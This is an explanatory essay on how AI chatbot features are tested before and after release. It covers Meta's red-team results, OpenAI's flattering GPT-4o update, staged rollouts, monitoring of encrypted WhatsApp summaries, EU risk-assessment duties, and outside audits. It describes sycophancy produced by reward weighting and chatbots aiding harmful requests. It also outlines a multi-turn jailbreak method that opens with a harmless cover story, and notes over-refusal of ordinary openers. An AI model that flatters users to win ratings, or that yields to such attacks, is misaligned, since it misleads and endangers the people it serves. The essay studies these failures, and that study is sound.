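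A failure rate of 66.8% means that the chatbot broke the rules in about two-thirds of the tests in that category. The rate can't be applied to ordinary conversations, because red-teamers write prompts that are likely to cause trouble. At that rate, a billion messages would produce about 6,700 failures if one message in 100,000 resembled those prompts, and about 67 if one in 10 million did. The chatbot was also not necessarily safer on suicide than on sexual exploitation, because one set of prompts may have been harder than the other.

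The results also depend on the rules Meta's graders used. If the graders followed the internal guidelines that Reuters published two months later, flirting with a child would have counted as a pass.

Such a test is most useful for comparing versions of the same product, or for stopping a launch. A company can hold back a chatbot that fails most tests on child sexual exploitation without a precise forecast of traffic. If Meta's account is right, red-teaming worked as intended here. The figures provide no evidence of how the chatbots already in Meta's apps at the time would have performed.

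The New Mexico jury later found that Meta had broken state consumer law. The penalty was $375 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* reports that the jury considered Meta's public statements about safety, its enforcement of the ban on under-13s and its recommendation algorithms, among other things. The verdict was about Meta's social media platforms, not the unreleased chatbot.

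### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through review.

The model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared the results with those for the old version.

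OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much. OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the model despite a few testers' unease because the figures were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

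By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted only about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger user group would probably have missed the problem too, because it would have liked the model just as much as the small one did. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and sometimes to add a trial with volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

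### Why engagement measures can reward bad behaviour

In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answers training favours. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

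An A/B test that relies on the same kind of ratings won't reveal this fault, because the model was trained to score well on them. Other measures of engagement, such as time spent and return visits, have a similar weakness, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot comes back more often, which looks like success.

Immediate ratings can also miss harm that appears later. A user who hears that quitting her job today would be brave may press thumbs-up and regret quitting a month later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Average ratings can also hide the worst cases. If 1,000 people slightly prefer the new tone and one of them stops taking his medication because of it, the average rating still goes up.

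User ratings remain a good way to find faults that annoy the user, such as a six-fingered hand on a sticker, but they often miss faults that the user enjoys or that harm somebody else.

### How long a rare fault takes to surface

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it affected so many conversations. Rare faults take longer to find. Suppose a feature would be used a billion times a day at full release, and the company first releases it to 1% of users, who use it 10 million times a day. A one-in-a-million fault then occurs ten times a day. If people report 1% of failures, the company receives one report every ten days on average. The chance that it receives none during the first stage is 37% if that stage lasts ten days and 74% if it lasts three.

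Staff may not recognise a fault from a single report, since an app of this size gets plenty of other complaints. If they need five similar reports to see a pattern, they will wait 50 days on average, and the fault will occur about 500 times in that time.

If the company released the feature to everyone at once, it would receive five reports in half a day, also after about 500 failures. The expected number of failures before detection is *k*/*r*, where *k* is the number of reports the company needs and *r* is the share of failures that people report. This number doesn't depend on how many users have the feature. Releasing to a small group first limits the harm after detection, while staff look for the cause and switch the feature off.

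| | 1% of users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for five reports | 50 days | Half a day |
| Failures during that wait | 500 | 500 |
| Failures during a three-day response | 30 | 3,000 |

To detect the fault after fewer failures, the company can make reporting easier or look for failures itself. A team that reads a random 10,000 of the 10 million daily outputs has only about a 1% chance each day of seeing one of the ten failures. Even at this low reporting rate, the company would learn of a failure ten times faster from reports.

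The first users in a staged release also need to resemble later ones. Snap's first users of My AI were unusually young, and Google's trials of AI Overviews missed the advice to eat rocks because hardly anyone had searched for information about eating rocks.

### Monitoring inside encrypted messages

A company can only monitor output it can see. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a chat can read them. Summarising unread messages usually takes more computing power than a phone has, but an ordinary server would need access to the messages' contents. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the company tries to provide features like this without gaining access to the messages.

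The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app. It connects through another company's relay so Meta cannot see the phone's internet address. Before sending any messages, it checks that the server is running software listed in a log kept by a third party. It then encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and the chosen server environment hold.

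The model writes the summary in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of the server that Meta's staff should not be able to look into. The summary goes back to the phone encrypted, and the server keeps no messages after the session. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited the system, explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the design is meant to prevent even Meta from learning anything meaningful about the messages.

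The sealed environment that keeps WhatsApp messages private from Meta during summarization also prevents the company from seeing bad summaries. Meta's engineers acknowledge this conflict, writing that any service at scale needs some way to identify failures, since even uncommon ones may affect many users. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, lists what may leave the sealed environment, mainly approved types of log entry, numerical counters and limited technical diagnostics. Meta will therefore know if the software crashes, but a summary that wrongly says a friend's operation went badly will probably be counted as a successful request.

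Meta also cannot monitor its filters in the usual way. Some models in the system classify the text they receive, and Meta designed the system so that the company cannot see even how much traffic reaches them, since that might reveal the classifications.

It therefore depends heavily on users to report errors. WhatsApp lets them record and export what they sent to the system and what came back, but this setting is off by default. People also ask for a summary because they haven't read the messages, so they may not notice that it is wrong. If the feature wrote 100 million summaries a day, one in 100,000 was seriously wrong, and users reported one error in 1,000, there would be 1,000 serious errors and one report each day.

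Meta can make up for some of this by testing on invented or donated conversations and repeating the tests whenever it changes the model. The log helps outsiders a little, because it covers model files as well as software, so researchers can see that something has changed.

Giving up the encryption would make monitoring easier, but users would lose a great deal of privacy. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some of its AI projects may see certain personal information. Few people would want a contractor to read their family's messages to improve the summaries.

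### The European duty to assess risk before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks before they launch certain features. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to children, including "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. They must send their reports to the European Commission and take effective steps to reduce the risks.

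The European Commission first enforced this duty against TikTok Lite, an app with no generative feature. The app, which TikTok released in France and Spain in spring 2024, gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) says that it opened a case on 22 April because it was concerned that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently. Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024) reports that the Commission then closed the case without a fine or a finding that TikTok had broken the law.

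TikTok said it had made a preliminary assessment before entering its "trial markets of Spain and France". The statement appears in a passage of the Commission's decision quoted in *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, Mateescu's request for access to that assessment. The Commission still opened the case, so a company cannot count on a small first stage to postpone its duty to make an assessment.

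Google filed a special assessment for AI Overviews before releasing them in Europe, and the Commission was still reviewing it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025). By then people in some EU countries had been using the feature for months. Companies evidently have to file before launch but don't have to wait for approval. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, says AI Overviews started in only a few member states in early 2025, for regulatory reasons, and had reached every member state except France by October.

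Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025. In June the Commission was still expecting Meta's risk assessment of the chatbot "shortly", according to MLex's *Meta yet to file AI chatbot risk assessment report*. Meta may well have assessed the risks internally, but the Commission did not yet have a report to check.

The case against X over Grok is a more serious test of the duty. The European Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a special report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. X's annual reports were a poor substitute. Vergnolle found that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats these images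 as content made elsewhere.

The duty did not yet apply to ChatGPT when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the obligations apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is therefore unclear whether a change in the chatbot's personality would require an assessment.

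The law also relies on companies to judge their own products, at least at first. *Measuring Risk I*, from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared Meta's and TikTok's European risk reports with internal documents from American lawsuits and found significant gaps between what the companies said publicly and what they did.

### Tests of finished products by outsiders

Outsiders can check a finished product without relying on the company's own assessment. Researchers at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in this way in May and June 2026. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes 420 conversations in which an AI attacker started with a harmless cover story and worked towards a harmful request. The requests, in English and French, covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including child self-harm and terrorism.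 Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

For three of the products, the researchers tested both the interface that outside developers use and the public website, which may have extra filters and instructions.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded, developer interface | Attacks that succeeded, public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
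| Meta AI | No public interface | 5% |

Extra filters may explain ChatGPT's lower rate on the website, but the website also used different models, usually a smaller one. Meta AI did well because the score counts only successful attacks and it blocked 87% of the conversations outright. It blocked many of them at the harmless opening message, so it probably refuses some ordinary users too.

Meta AI's 5% looks very different from what CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found half a year earlier, when it helped supposed 13-year-olds with violent plans in 97% of its answers. Meta may have tightened its filters in the meantime, or the two sets of conversations may have triggered them differently. The McGill team also used Meta AI's own website, so its results may not hold for the assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

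Repeating a test often changed the result. Each combination of product, interface, language and request got up to three attempts, and in 27% of the combinations one attempt succeeded while another failed. If an attack works one time in three, all three attempts will fail about 30% of the time, making the product look safe.

Results also changed when Google released a new Gemini model during the audit. The overall success rate of attacks on Gemini barely moved, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks involving self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, and those involving cyberbullying rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. Although the samples are small, these shifts are a good reason to repeat an audit after each update. The attacker imitates a determined user, so none of the audit's rates apply to ordinary conversations.

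Meta has secretly tested its rivals' chatbots on a much larger scale. Hundreds of contractors created fake accounts for under-18s and sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, a Next Web article retelling a WIRED investigation, reports that one round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. Many prompts imitated a child in crisis, such as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors also sent pictures of knives, nooses and medical scenes.

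Meta called the tests responsible, standard industry practice and said it did not use the answers to train its own models. The three rivals had not authorised the tests, which their terms of service forbid. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said a long project with fake children's accounts went beyond standard evaluation and could make safety "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Some contractors worried that they were creating or storing illegal material, although two lawyers who saw examples for WIRED thought the material was not illegal.

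The project shows that a large company can afford this kind of testing. If the contractors divided the prompts equally, each chatbot received about 15,000. If a chatbot had no failures in that many prompts, its failure rate for prompts of that kind would probably be below 1 in 5,000. The results could help parents and regulators compare the products, but Meta is keeping them private.

### Learning from release or proving safety first

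After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Its best evidence is that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so a test based on older conversations would have given such advice too little weight. Rare faults are also hard to rule out before release, because showing that a fault occurs less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure, and few companies can produce that many realistic uses by themselves. Waiting for certainty would also keep useful features from people who want them.

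The case for proving a feature safe before launch rests on failures that companies could have found without releasing anything. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off before launch. A survey could have predicted the objections to Muse Image, and apps that undress people in photos existed long before X let Grok edit its users' pictures. Meta says it never released the chatbot described in the New Mexico documents because of what red-teaming found.

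Companies also don't always learn from release, even after years of experience with a problem. Steel and colleagues point out that a company loses users to competitors when its chatbot refuses too much, but rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else hears about the harm. In a case about scam advertisements, the European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta seems to have "failed to learn from previous experiences", although the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. The finding is preliminary, Meta can still contest it, and it isn't about a generative feature.

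Nobody can prove that a feature will never fail, so proof can only mean good evidence that a particular failure is rarer than an agreed limit. How much evidence a company needs before launch depends on how much harm the failure would do before the company learned of it. If a company needs five reports to notice a fault and 1% of failures are reported, it will learn of the fault after roughly 500 failures. That is acceptable when the fault is stickers with six fingers, but not when it is a chatbot encouraging suicide. If only one failure in 1,000 is reported, as in the example of encrypted summaries, the number rises to 5,000, so a company that can see fewer failures after launch needs to test more beforehand.
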